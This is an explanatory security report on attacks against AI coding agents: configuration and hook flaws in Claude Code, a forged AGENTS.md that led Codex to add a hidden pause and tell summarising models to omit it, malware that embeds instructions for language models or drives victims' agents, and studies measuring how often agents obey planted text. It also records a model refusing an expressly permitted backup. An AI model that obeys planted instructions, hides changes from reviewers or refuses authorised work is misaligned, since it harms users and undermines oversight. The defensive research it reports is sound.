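The attack on Copilot needed the model to follow planted text at least once, but three flaws in Claude Code could be exploited whatever the model did. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), researchers at Check Point, describe putting settings in a project and then opening it as a victim would. The harness completed the attack by acting on those settings.

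The researchers began with hooks, shell commands that run automatically. A project's settings could include hooks, so anyone able to add files to a shared repository could choose commands to run on other developers' machines. The researchers wrote a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code first displayed a dialog asking whether they trusted the folder, with a notice that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They expected a second request before the hook ran, as with other shell commands, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the first.

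Anthropic received the report on 21 July 2025 and completed its fix on 26 August. The fix clarified the warning that developers see when they open a project with untrusted configuration, making the consequences of accepting easier to understand. Developers still had to judge whether the project was safe.

The second flaw bypassed even this warning. Claude Code connects to outside tools through Model Context Protocol servers, which it starts by running commands listed in a project file. By then the dialog warned about such commands, but two settings could approve a project's servers in advance, which saved teams from approving them one by one. The project itself could supply these settings, so an attacker could put a command and its approval in the same repository. When the researchers tried this, the calculator appeared on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it. They reported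 the flaw on 3 September, and by 22 September Anthropic had changed Claude Code so that no server could start before the user approved it. The Hacker News (2026) lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10 for both this flaw and the one involving hooks.

The third flaw could expose a user's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer and determines who pays, without running a command. Claude Code read the address of the model's server from its settings, and a project could change that address. The researchers had changed it to route the traffic through a program that let them read it. They saw that Claude Code sent several requests before they answered the trust dialog, each containing their full API key. If a project had set a malicious address, these requests would have sent the key to an attacker as soon as the victim started Claude Code in the project's folder.

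An attacker with a stolen key could use a model for free and also get at a team's files. Several developers' keys can belong to one workspace, an area on Anthropic's servers where they share files, and any of the keys gives access to all the files. The service allowed downloads only of files that Claude had generated, not of files that users had uploaded, so Donenfeld and Vanunu asked Claude to make an exact copy of an uploaded file, which they could then download. An attacker could also delete a team's files or use up its credits. The researchers reported the flaw on 28 October, and by 28 December Anthropic had stopped Claude Code from sending any requests before the user had trusted the folder.

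All the fixes were in place before Check Point published its findings in February 2026. These flaws were in ordinary software, so Anthropic could correct the order of events for every user with an update.

An attacker could spread such settings by adding them to a useful contribution, publishing an attractive project, or taking over one employee's account. Donenfeld and Vanunu note that reviewers tend to check configuration less closely than code. An agent could also have added a hook itself, if planted text had led the model to propose the edit and the developer had approved it. After that one injection, the hook would have run a command at the start of every later session.

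### A dependency that rewrites AGENTS.md

In NVIDIA's test of Codex, a software library changed the agent's configuration. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) dates NVIDIA's publication of the test to 20 April 2026. The company's red team, the employees who test systems by attacking them, had reported the attack to OpenAI more than nine months earlier.

NVIDIA set up a small program that printed "Hello, World!" and depended on a malicious library written by its red team. The library checked whether it was running in Codex's environment and did nothing harmful anywhere else, so a developer trying it on an ordinary computer would have noticed nothing. The red team switched off Codex's internet access and asked it to change the greeting.

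During the build, the library ran and created a malicious AGENTS.md. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute pause to the program, not to mention it, and to treat these instructions as taking priority over anything the developer asked for. Codex followed them. It also followed an instruction to add a code comment asking any AI system that summarised the change to leave out the pause. A second model read the code and complied, so the summary presented to human reviewers did not mention the pause.

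The forged file included an instruction to ignore the developer's request, and the finished program in NVIDIA's post still has the old greeting. Anyone who ran the program would have waited five minutes and then seen that greeting, so the tampering would not have stayed hidden for long. A real attacker would probably let the agent complete the requested work and add something harder to notice.

OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether reviewers could see the change. NVIDIA replied that attackers could use AI to adapt their methods and that manual review had limits. On 19 August 2025 OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the existing risk, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, because the attacker must already be able to run code.

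OpenAI's reasoning is sound for the attack in the test. The library was part of the finished program, so its author could have put a five-minute pause in the library without involving Codex. Using Codex did help the attacker in one way, because the agent wrote the pause into the project's own code, where it would remain after the team removed the library. But a library that can overwrite AGENTS.md can often overwrite source files too, so part of the benefit of using the agent is concealment. A change that the agent makes and describes in a reassuring summary may attract less suspicion than an unexplained edit.

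The argument is weaker if the agent that reads AGENTS.md has greater privileges than whoever wrote it. Elad Meged of Novee Security found such a case in OpenAI's repository, where an automated process ran Codex twice in a shared folder. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that an attacker could get malicious instructions into AGENTS.md during the first run. The second run had greater privileges and treated the file as trusted.

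Meged presented the full attack in August 2026. According to Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), it could start from a single malicious GitHub issue, so the attacker did not need to compromise a dependency first. OpenAI separated the two runs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. OpenAI's answer to NVIDIA still holds for a library with the same access as the agent, but Meged's attack shows that a forged instruction file can add a serious risk of its own.

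### How MITRE ATLAS classified these attacks

By the autumn of 2025, researchers had reported enough attacks of this kind for MITRE, an American non-profit, to give them a category in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each entry in the catalogue describes a technique, meaning a general method that may work against many products. In the September 2025 update, MITRE and the security company Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques involving agents, including one called Modify AI Agent Configuration.

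The same update introduced ratings for the evidence behind each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research or an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has succeeded in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system with AI. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham (2026) reports that by May 2026, ATLAS users could filter techniques by these ratings.

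The table gives the ratings of four techniques in the July 2026 version of the catalogue (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). Only two of them date from autumn 2025.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Date added | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Hides planted text from people or automated filters | 12 March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Corrupt AI Model | Damages a malicious model file so that a scanner cannot read it properly | 14 April 2025 | Realized |
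| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes configuration files to influence every agent that uses them | 30 September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Makes planted instructions take effect only after a later event | 4 November 2025 | Demonstrated |

Modify AI Agent Configuration covers changes to an agent's basic instructions, its sources of knowledge and the settings of its tools. MITRE ATLAS emphasises that such a change can outlast any one agent and affect all agents that share the files. The definition also includes disabling a control that requires human approval, as the Copilot attack did. It applies whether a person, a program or the agent makes the change, so it also covers the malicious library in NVIDIA's research.

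MITRE's LLM Prompt Obfuscation technique includes tiny text, text in the same colour as the background, and instructions hidden in images or file metadata. It also includes text encoded so that a filter does not recognise it. Pillar's invisible characters are a clear example, although MITRE had added the technique six days before Pillar published its attack.

Delay Execution of LLM Instructions gets around a defence in which some agents block certain tools while responding to a message that brought untrusted text into the context. An attacker can word the planted instruction so that it applies only when the user sends another message or mentions a keyword. By then the block may have ended, although the instruction is still available to the model. A delayed instruction has to remain in the context or the agent's memory until it is triggered. A rewritten configuration file can also take effect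 later, even after the harness has discarded the original conversation.

A rating of "Demonstrated" does not indicate how often an attack succeeds or which products are still vulnerable. It also does not rule out criminal use, because MITRE bases the rating on the incidents it knows about and has assessed.

Corrupt AI Model has a higher rating but uses a much older method. The attack uses a file containing an AI model that someone might download and run. Some formats for such files allow code to run while a program is loading the model. An attacker can put malicious code near the beginning of the file and deliberately damage a later part. The program runs the code, then reaches the damaged part and stops with an error. A scanner that expects an intact file may fail to analyse it, and the file gets through if the surrounding software accepts files that couldn't be scanned. Malware authors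 were exploiting how scanners read files long before language models existed, and this attack doesn't require a model to read or follow an instruction.

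## 2025: the first malware with text written for a language model

In 2025 security companies began to find malware containing sentences written for language models. Some were meant to make a model report the file as harmless if a defender used the model to inspect it. Others were instructions for a model that the malware itself used to do part of the attack, such as writing commands or finding files worth stealing.

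Text meant to mislead a model that is inspecting malware is a form of prompt injection. Malware that gets its commands from a model doesn't need prompt injection, because it can send a request as any other user would, and the model may not detect anything wrong with it.

### Text for the model that inspects the file

FRUITSHELL, from January 2025, is a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and runs the commands it receives. It is a short script in PowerShell, a Windows command language, with variables named after fruit. In a comment at the top, the author told AI tools that the file was harmless and needed no analysis, and claimed it had an innocent mathematical purpose. Fetterman (2026) points out in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* that the script does no such mathematics. PowerShell ignores comments, so the text has no effect when the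 script runs.

Fetterman is a researcher at Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first reached VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four separate actors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes FRUITSHELL as publicly available and lists it as observed in real operations, so other attackers could easily have copied the comment.

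The copying suggests that attackers thought the comment worth adding, but it isn't evidence that the comment worked. Adding it takes almost no effort, and even the best techniques of this kind succeeded in only about 35 per cent of Talos's test runs. Exact copying helps defenders, because a search for one phrase finds all ten scripts.

Some of this text may have come from security professionals. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* reports that Talos traced one piece of evasion text to an instructor who teaches red teams. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. It may well be the FRUITSHELL comment, although the article does not name it.

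The next known example was Skynet, the Windows program that quit if it detected a virtual machine. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point Research found that it was half finished. It set up resources it never used, and it printed the private keys and network records it collected instead of sending them to anyone. It also started a client for Tor, an anonymising network, which an attacker could have used later. Check Point could only guess whether the author had included the text for a practical purpose, out of curiosity or as a personal statement.

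The text contained instructions for the model to forget its previous instructions, take on an unrelated task and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point made sure its model could not do any damage, then gave the code to OpenAI's o3. The model continued its analysis and did not give the requested reply. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 did not follow the instructions either. These two results don't show that the text would fail on every model, but Check Point thought it was probably not close to working and that a successful attack would need much more skill and precision.

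The wording suggests some reasons why the injection failed. The text began with the best-known formula in prompt injection, which developers had presumably trained their models to resist. The instructions were also muddled, since the new task applied to the next piece of code, and the model was supposed to give the clean verdict to show that it had understood, not as a conclusion about the file. To obey, a model would have had to abandon the analyst's task completely.

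FRUITSHELL's comment gives a false description of the file. Models that read code normally use comments as evidence of what the code does, so the comment could mislead a model without the model obeying any order. A model could also detect the false description by comparing the comment with the rest of the script, which is only a few lines long.

Talos considers FRUITSHELL the first malware with text written for a language model, while Check Point called Skynet the "first attempted proof-of-concept". FRUITSHELL is older, but Check Point published its analysis of Skynet in June 2025, more than four months before Google reported on FRUITSHELL.

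### Malware that asks a model for its commands

In July 2025 Ukraine's government reported malware that got its commands from a language model. According to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from the country's communications security service (SSSCIP), attackers posed as a ministry representative and emailed government bodies from a compromised account. The attachment contained a program that SSSCIP calls LAMEHUG and Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. SSSCIP linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russian special services control. Google also attributes it to APT28, without qualification.

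According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the program posed as an image generator and guided the victim through a series of steps. In the background, it sent requests in ordinary English to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for writing code, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. One request was for Windows commands to collect details of the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy office documents and PDFs into one folder. The program asked for replies containing only commands because it ran them without checking them. It then sent the results to a server the attackers controlled.

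An administrator might want the same commands for legitimate reasons, so the model was unlikely to refuse. The malware's authors could have written these simple commands into the program, but requesting them from a model kept them out of the file, where a scanner might have recognised them. The model might also word the commands differently each time.

Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. MalTerminal, a Windows program that prompts GPT-4 to write ransomware or a reverse shell, may be older. But The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, and it may have been a proof of concept or a red-team tool.

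### Prompts for agents already on the victim's machine

PROMPTSTEAL needed access to a hosted model, and Google thinks its creators probably got it with stolen tokens. The malware in the Nx attack of August 2025 used the victims' own agents instead. Nx is a popular tool for building software, distributed through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. An attacker stole a token for publishing Nx packages and released malicious versions. Kurmi (2025) reports that they appeared at about 22:32 UTC on 26 August and stayed online for just over five hours.

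Most of the theft relied on ordinary code. The malware collected access tokens and other secrets and published them in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account. It also checked whether the victim had a command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and asked it to search the computer and write a list of interesting files. The malware then tried to publish those files too. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* cites a researcher who described this as an evolution of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools already on a machine.

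The malware ran with the developer's permissions, so its prompt reached the agent as if the developer had typed it. The attack could still fail if the model refused or the harness limited what the agent could do.

The cloud security company Wiz analysed data from more than a thousand victims. Its report, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, found that about half of them had at least one of the three AI agents the malware tried to use. Almost a quarter of the interactions with Claude ended in a refusal. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because by default it could only work inside the project folder. Some agents had no credit or valid login. Some copies of Claude would not start in the mode that skips approval prompts because the user had not yet approved that mode. In many other cases the agent searched only the Nx folder, and the malware published 14 or 15 files of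 no value. Overall, the AI step led to stolen data in less than a quarter of cases.

GitGuardian (2025), which searches public code for leaked credentials, counted 1,079 compromised systems and found an AI client on 33 per cent of them. The malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems, and the requested list appeared on 95 of these, which is 26 per cent of the targeted systems and about 9 per cent of all compromised systems. GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused, some explicitly. But a missing list does not prove a refusal, since Wiz found several more mundane causes.

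The attacker used at least three versions of the prompt. One listed patterns for finding keys and cryptocurrency wallets, another described the agent as an authorised security tester, and a third presented the job as a plain search for configuration files. Wiz found that the claim about security testing led to refusals. The attacker had probably added it to make the request look legitimate.

The agents added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in about 20,000 files from this step, compared with more than 2,000 verified secrets from the whole attack. It saw no successful cryptocurrency theft. Attackers did far more damage with the stolen GitHub tokens, which they used to make private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

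The malware Google calls QUIETVAULT appears to be the same malware or a close relative. According to Google, it steals GitHub and npm tokens, publishes them in a new public repository and prompts local AI tools to look for more secrets. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes attackers who used language models to help collect credentials and went from a developer's machine to full control of a cloud account in less than 72 hours. Google Cloud links this intrusion to a compromised npm package containing QUIETVAULT. The attackers got into the cloud by abusing the trust between an automated build service and the cloud platform, a step that did not require a model.

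Mandiant, Google's incident response business, also investigated a case in which QUIETVAULT prompted a local AI tool. But it did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, because most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. The Nx figures support that view, but they come from a first attempt in which the attacker was still changing the prompts. In 2026, attackers found more lasting ways to use victims' agents, including planted instruction files.

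### What a scanner can still see

Traditional scanners look for patterns from known malware, so they have less to match if a model supplies part of the code during the attack. But the malware still needs a prompt and a way to reach a model. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro point out in *LABScon25 Replay* that malware developers usually write their prompts and API keys directly into the program, where defenders can search for them.

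| Malware | What the file does not contain | What is visible in the file | What is visible when it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | The attacker's later commands | The comment for AI tools and the reverse shell's code | A connection to the attacker's server |
| PROMPTSTEAL | The Windows commands | The prompts and details for reaching the model | Calls to Hugging Face, the commands, and documents leaving the machine |
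| Nx malware | Code for the wider file search | The prompts, the code that starts the agents, and the code that steals tokens | An agent searching the disk, and a new public repository |

The two researchers, from the security company SentinelOne, searched a year of VirusTotal data for API keys and found more than 6,000 different keys in over 7,000 files. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of these files were not malicious and contained leaked keys. A key alone is therefore weak evidence of malware. The researchers also searched programs for prompts and used small language models to judge whether each prompt was malicious, which led them to MalTerminal. As with other AI-assisted analysis, an attacker might write a prompt to mislead the model that judges it.

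Talos released a similar search tool, CAIRN, in September 2026. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the tool works from records about a file, such as extracted text and observed behaviour, so analysts do not have to download or run the malware. Its filters look for signs such as model providers' web addresses, key formats and sentences addressed to AI analysts. A harmless chatbot could also contain a provider's address, so CAIRN then looks for combinations of signs that suggest an attack.

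Malware authors can encrypt the prompts their malware sends to a model and decrypt them just before use. Google has seen newer PROMPTSTEAL samples with more obfuscation. But the model still has to receive a readable request, and its answer has to return to the victim's machine. Researchers at Splunk intercepted the answers to PROMPTSTEAL and reconstructed the commands it ran. Text meant to mislead a model inspecting the malware can't be encrypted this way. As Fetterman notes, the model has to read it in plain text, so defenders can always search for it.

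The call to the model can also reveal the malware. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro told O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, that a request to Gemini would stand out on a network where nobody used it. It would stand out less in a company whose programs call models all day. Sancho also thought such malware was more likely to fail because it depended on an outside service, whose provider can disable the account. The Nx malware largely avoided both problems by using the victim's own agent and account.

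Some malware developers want the model to rewrite the malware itself, so that each copy looks different to a scanner. Google found a program called PROMPTFLUX that could request new versions of its code from Gemini. In the copies Google examined, the self-updating function was switched off and the program could not compromise a machine. Google disabled the associated accounts and infrastructure. The security consultant Tony Gee, citing the researcher Marcus Hutchins, told O'Flaherty that the method did not work because Gemini lacked the knowledge to evade antivirus software. That criticism applied to the Gemini model of the time, and stronger models may do better.

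### A vote among several models

CLOSEDQUORUM, which Talos disclosed in September 2026, is a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. It uses language models to choose its tasks, whereas PROMPTSTEAL used a model to work out how to do tasks its developers had already chosen. Most such programs take orders from a command-and-control server, which the attacker runs and defenders try to find and block. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM as the first publicly documented Windows malware to delegate these decisions to a panel of commercial models.

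The program can query up to four models: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. It prompts each in turn to pick an action from a short fixed menu, such as stealing data, injecting code into another program or making sure the malware survives a restart. The models must answer in a set format so that the program can count the votes. It then runs the existing module for the winning action. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* explains that DeepSeek's choice wins a tie. If DeepSeek gives no usable answer, Qwen's choice wins, then Mistral's, then Gemini's. For example, if DeepSeek and Gemini vote to steal data while Qwen and Mistral vote to inject code, the program steals data.

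The menu limits the damage a bad answer can do, because a model cannot make the program run a command that does not exist. Using several providers also gives the attacker some protection if one refuses a request or closes the account. But the program still depends on outside services, including the chat service Discord, which it uses to send the models' decisions and the stolen data to the attacker. According to SC Media, Talos recommends looking for signs such as an unfamiliar program that sends similar requests to several models within a short time and also contacts Discord.

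Talos could confirm the voting procedure only by reading the program's code, because the public copy had placeholders instead of API keys and a Discord address, and the analysts never saw a complete run. In development versions, keys could be added when the program was built, and Talos believes that the developer meant to supply a customised copy to each criminal customer. Talos linked the developer to forum posts about credit card fraud dating back to 2025. It could not confirm that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack.

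The analysts therefore could not find out whether the four models would cooperate. The program openly tells them that they are planning a malware attack, which seems likely to cause refusals. It is also unclear whether their votes would work better than a fixed sequence of actions. A thief would probably want to run most of the actions on the menu anyway, and a conventional program can run them in order without a model. A fixed sequence can also continue without a human operator, which is Fetterman's main argument for the design. A model would have an advantage if it could respond sensibly to what it found on a particular machine, but nobody has shown that CLOSEDQUORUM does this.

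Malware that uses models also still seemed rare. Fetterman expected to find dozens of documented families when he began the CAIRN project, but Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026) reports that he found only nine, several of them researchers' demonstrations. Months of searching uncovered about 20 more samples that nobody had publicly reported. In October 2026 Cisco Talos (2026) announced that it had observed NIK C2, another AI-integrated command-and-control framework, in the wild.

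### How much of this malware reaches its targets

The largest count of AI-related malware comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 examined 405 samples and found only 12 of them on customers' protected machines. Palo Alto Networks' products detected all 12 with existing methods, such as running files in a sandbox and looking for suspicious behaviour. Unit 42 concluded that most of this malware exists only in research collections and tests.

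The study's records from customers' machines cover December 2024 to June 2025, and its network records also end in June 2025, although its title suggests that it describes August 2026. Google first identified PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025, and the Nx attack came two months later. The study therefore provides almost no evidence of how common these methods became after their first known uses.

Unit 42's definition of AI-enabled malware is broad. It covers programs that use a model, programs written with a model's help, and conventional malware with an AI product's name in its filename. Eight of the 12 samples that Unit 42 lists from customers' machines belong to FunkSec, a ransomware family that researchers think was partly written with a language model. The others were a fake recipe application, a fake Dropbox installer, a password stealer, and a malicious component distributed with AI-themed bait.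 Unit 42 does not say that any of the 12 calls a model while running or contains text meant to mislead one.

The 3 per cent figure is a share of the files Unit 42 collected, not of attacks. Unit 42 took its samples from its own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research, and such sources contain many demonstrations that never had a victim. A count of files also does not measure how far each one spread. The fake recipe application alone appeared at more than 50 organisations.

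The perfect detection record is limited evidence because it covers only 12 files. A product that missed one file in five would catch 12 independent files in a row about 7 per cent of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). These files were not independent, because they came from only five families. The same product would catch one file from each family about 33 per cent of the time. Unit 42 could also only look for files that someone had already identified, so its study excluded malware that everyone had missed.

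The study gives good reason not to treat the number of samples on VirusTotal as a measure of danger. Talos's short list of families and Mandiant's view of 2025 support this. Unit 42's argument about behaviour may also apply to some malware that calls a model, because PROMPTSTEAL still has to copy documents and send them out, whether a person or a model wrote the commands.

Existing defences were not enough against the Nx attack. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose secrets had leaked, and the vast majority said they had not known of the attack until then. The malware had often published the secrets from developers' personal GitHub accounts, which their employers' monitoring did not cover. That gap in monitoring would have existed even if the malware had never prompted an agent.

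## 2026: how often agents obey planted instructions

The Nx attack gave only a rough idea of how often agents obey a stranger's instructions, because too many other factors affected its results. In four controlled studies published in 2026, researchers planted text they had written in material that agents read, then counted how often the agents acted on it. Forever Security, by contrast, tested a file found on a customer's machine. None of the four studies covered malware analysis, which Talos tested separately.

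### Skills whose harm depends on context

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who adds instructions to an otherwise useful skill, which a user then installs. The researchers altered 23 skills and paired the planted instructions with ordinary tasks, which gave 202 combinations. Thirty of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as one to delete all of the user's files. Another 41 could be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances.

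One of these, in a skill for making presentations, told the agent to upload a backup of each edited file to a central server. This is reasonable if the user's employer runs the server but document theft if a stranger does, and nothing in the skill shows who owns it.

The researchers ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the companies' own harnesses, inside isolated containers. Another model checked the record of commands to decide whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction. For the context-dependent instructions, the paper's main text reports success rates from 41 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Its appendix gives 8.6 per cent and 67.6 per cent for the same models on the same test. Haiku has the lowest rate and Gemini 3 Flash the highest in both places, but the detailed results do not support 41 per cent as the minimum.

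Only the appendix has a figure for every model and policy, so it better shows whether added safety policies helped. One version of the policy forbade the action, for example by banning file transfers to unapproved destinations. This cut the attacks' average success rate across eleven models from 42.5 to 30.3 per cent. The rate fell from 30 to 6.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 27 to 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, but Gemini 3 Flash still obeyed planted instructions 57 per cent of the time, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose slightly.

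Another version of the policy expressly allowed the action, so the agent was supposed to carry it out. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 86 per cent of cases, but Opus 4.5 did so in only 1.4 per cent, far less often than with no policy. In one case Opus's response described the policy itself as malicious. A model this cautious resists planted instructions well, but its owner may have trouble getting it to do legitimate tasks such as making backups.

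Plainly harmful instructions, which no policy could justify, worked in 8.5 per cent of single runs with Haiku 4.5, 16 per cent with Opus 4.5 and 68 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Putting the harmful steps in a script that came with the skill raised the success rate from 54 to 63 per cent for plainly harmful instructions and from 54 to 72 per cent for context-dependent ones, often because the model ran the script without reading it.

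Models were better at spotting a planted instruction when their only task was to vet the skill. Seven models approved 88 to 99 per cent of the clean skills, but only 4 to 35 per cent of the altered ones.

### A README that asks for a private file

An agent that sets up a project usually follows the steps in its README, even though a README is not a configuration file. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can edit a project's documentation but cannot access the victim's machine. They took 500 real READMEs from projects in five programming languages and added a step that would send a private file to an outside server. Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, then worked through the instructions. The researchers repeated each experiment three times with different random selections of 200 READMEs. They counted an attack as successful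 only if the private data left the machine.

The attack succeeded in up to 85 per cent of cases, according to the paper's summary. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* gives about 84 per cent for direct commands, and about 91 per cent when the command was two links away from the README. Suggestions worked less well than commands because the agent tended to skip them as optional.

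The transfer method also affected how often the agent obeyed. In a smaller test with seven attempts per variant, the agent uploaded the file six times when the README told it to, but emailed it only once. Kao and colleagues think the model had learned to be careful with email but not with other equally dangerous transfers.

The study reports no control in which the agent worked from the original READMEs. This is a minor weakness, since an agent has little reason to send a private file to an unknown server unless something tells it to. A bigger limitation is that the 85 per cent figure comes from one agent with one model. The researchers tested four other models only in a simulation, with 150 trials each, and counted any call to a function that would have leaked data. Depending on the model, this happened in 46 to 79 per cent of trials.

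Kao and colleagues also asked 15 people at a European university, mostly from technical fields, to review three altered READMEs each. No one identified the planted step. In 24 of the 45 reviews they noticed nothing unusual, in 18 they commented only on grammar or odd phrasing, and in three they expressed vague unease about something else in the file.

The reviewers were asked to suggest improvements to clarity and completeness, and nobody had told them to look for an attack. The result therefore applies to ordinary reading, and reviewers checking for security problems might notice the step more often. The sample is also small. If each reviewer had an 18 per cent chance of noticing the step, all 15 would still miss it about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

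Some models did much better than the human reviewers at judging whether a README was safe. GPT-4o and o3 each flagged 90 per cent of the altered files and none of the clean ones. But when the planted step was in a linked file, GPT-4o flagged only 30 per cent and o3 only 10 per cent. Kao and colleagues conclude that no detector was reliable. That is fair for linked files but seems too harsh for these two models when the planted step was in the README itself.

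### A skill file that stops a model from refusing

Planted text can also make a model answer questions it would normally refuse. In *Poisoned Skills*, Manjusha and Emani (2026) considered an attacker who controls a file that the harness loads into the agent's system message. They filled the file with a jailbreak, text designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. Their agent had no tools and only answered questions. They asked each of seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 270 forbidden questions.

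This study had the clearest control. With a harmless one-sentence file in place of the jailbreak, the models gave forbidden answers to nine of the 1,890 questions, or 0.5 per cent. With the jailbreak they gave 846, or 44.8 per cent. The questions and the agent were the same, so the file caused the increase. However, Manjusha and Emani did not test whether the jailbreak works as well when a user types it into the chat, so the study does not show that skill files are an especially effective place to put one.

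The rate ranged from 13.7 per cent for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68.9 per cent for Gemma 4. The order of the models hardly changed when the researchers disguised the questions with invisible characters or phonetic spelling. Neither disguise raised the average, and phonetic spelling lowered it to 30 per cent. It is unclear how an attacker would use these disguises, because the study assumes that the attacker cannot alter the user's questions.

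A safety classifier judged the answers, and the researchers had not yet compared its judgements with human ones. The questions covered legal and health advice as well as malware and physical harm, so some of the forbidden answers were probably much less dangerous than others. The attack has no effect until somebody asks a forbidden question, so it seems a greater danger to an organisation that offers a chatbot to the public than to a developer working alone.

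### How planted text gains authority

Developers train models to prioritize messages with higher role labels, and tool output ranks at or near the bottom. An attacker whose text arrives as tool output therefore benefits if the harness later loads the same text under a higher label. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined how twelve harnesses assign these labels. They put random strings in files, settings and other sources, then looked for the strings in each harness's requests to the model.

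They confirmed 282 sources of text, between 15 and 41 per harness. About 65 per cent entered the context as system messages, 21 per cent as user messages, 3 per cent as assistant messages and 11 per cent as tool output. Products ranked the same kind of file differently. Codex and Claude Code load a project's instruction file as a user message, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi and Qwen Code load it as a system message. Some harnesses also gave a high rank to text that few people would think of as instructions, such as a project's file names or the notes in its version history.

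Text can also gain rank, or last longer, if the agent copies it. The researchers found 1,761 possible routes from one source to another that ranks higher or lasts longer. To test a route, they planted a request for the agent to copy an instruction into the second source. They then removed the planted request, restarted the agent with an unrelated one and checked whether it followed the copied instruction. The instruction was harmless, such as including a greeting in the reply.

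With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction reached the model on 75 per cent of the routes, and the agent followed it on 59 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same results. When the instruction reached the model, the agents therefore followed it about four times in five. The overall rate at which agents followed the instruction varied widely with both the harness and the model. With GPT-5.5, it was 39 per cent in Aider and 78 per cent in Cline. In Claude Code, it was 61 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 96 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini.

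These percentages count routes, and a real attacker might be able to use only a few of them. But some routes lead to the agent's own settings. In the mode that skips approval prompts, ten of the twelve agents could change their own configuration files, while Claude Code and Aider still asked the user first. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline reduce the risk.

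### Why the rates are not comparable

The four studies gave the attacker different powers and counted different things as success.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues | Part of an installed skill | The agent carries out the planted instruction | The same test with a policy that forbids or allows the action |
| Kao and colleagues | A step in a README or linked file | Private data leaves the machine | No control for the agent |
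| Manjusha and Emani | The file that forms the system message | The model answers a forbidden question | A harmless file |
| Li, Cui and colleagues | A source with a lower rank or shorter life | The agent copies a harmless instruction and later follows it | Different models in the same harness |

When Kao and colleagues gave the agent OpenDevin an altered README, it found the private file and issued the correct command to send it out, but its sandbox blocked the connection. The attack would count as a success in a study of obedience but not in a study of leaks.

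Even the same model in the same harness can obey planted instructions at very different rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash, running in Gemini CLI, obeyed 37 per cent of the context-dependent instructions in skills, according to the appendix of *SKILL-INJECT*. In the tests by Li, Cui and colleagues, it followed the copied instruction on 64 per cent of the routes. Adding a greeting is a much more innocent request than uploading someone's documents, which may explain part of the gap.

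Most of the commercial models in these studies are also out of date. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model behind the 85 per cent figure, was old when Kao and colleagues published their results in March 2026, and Schmotz and colleagues had tested Sonnet 4.5 a month earlier. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released newer generations than any of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the four studies.

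Newer models are not necessarily more resistant. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed planted skill instructions almost twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Phi-4, the oldest of the open-weight models, gave forbidden answers a third as often as Gemma 4.

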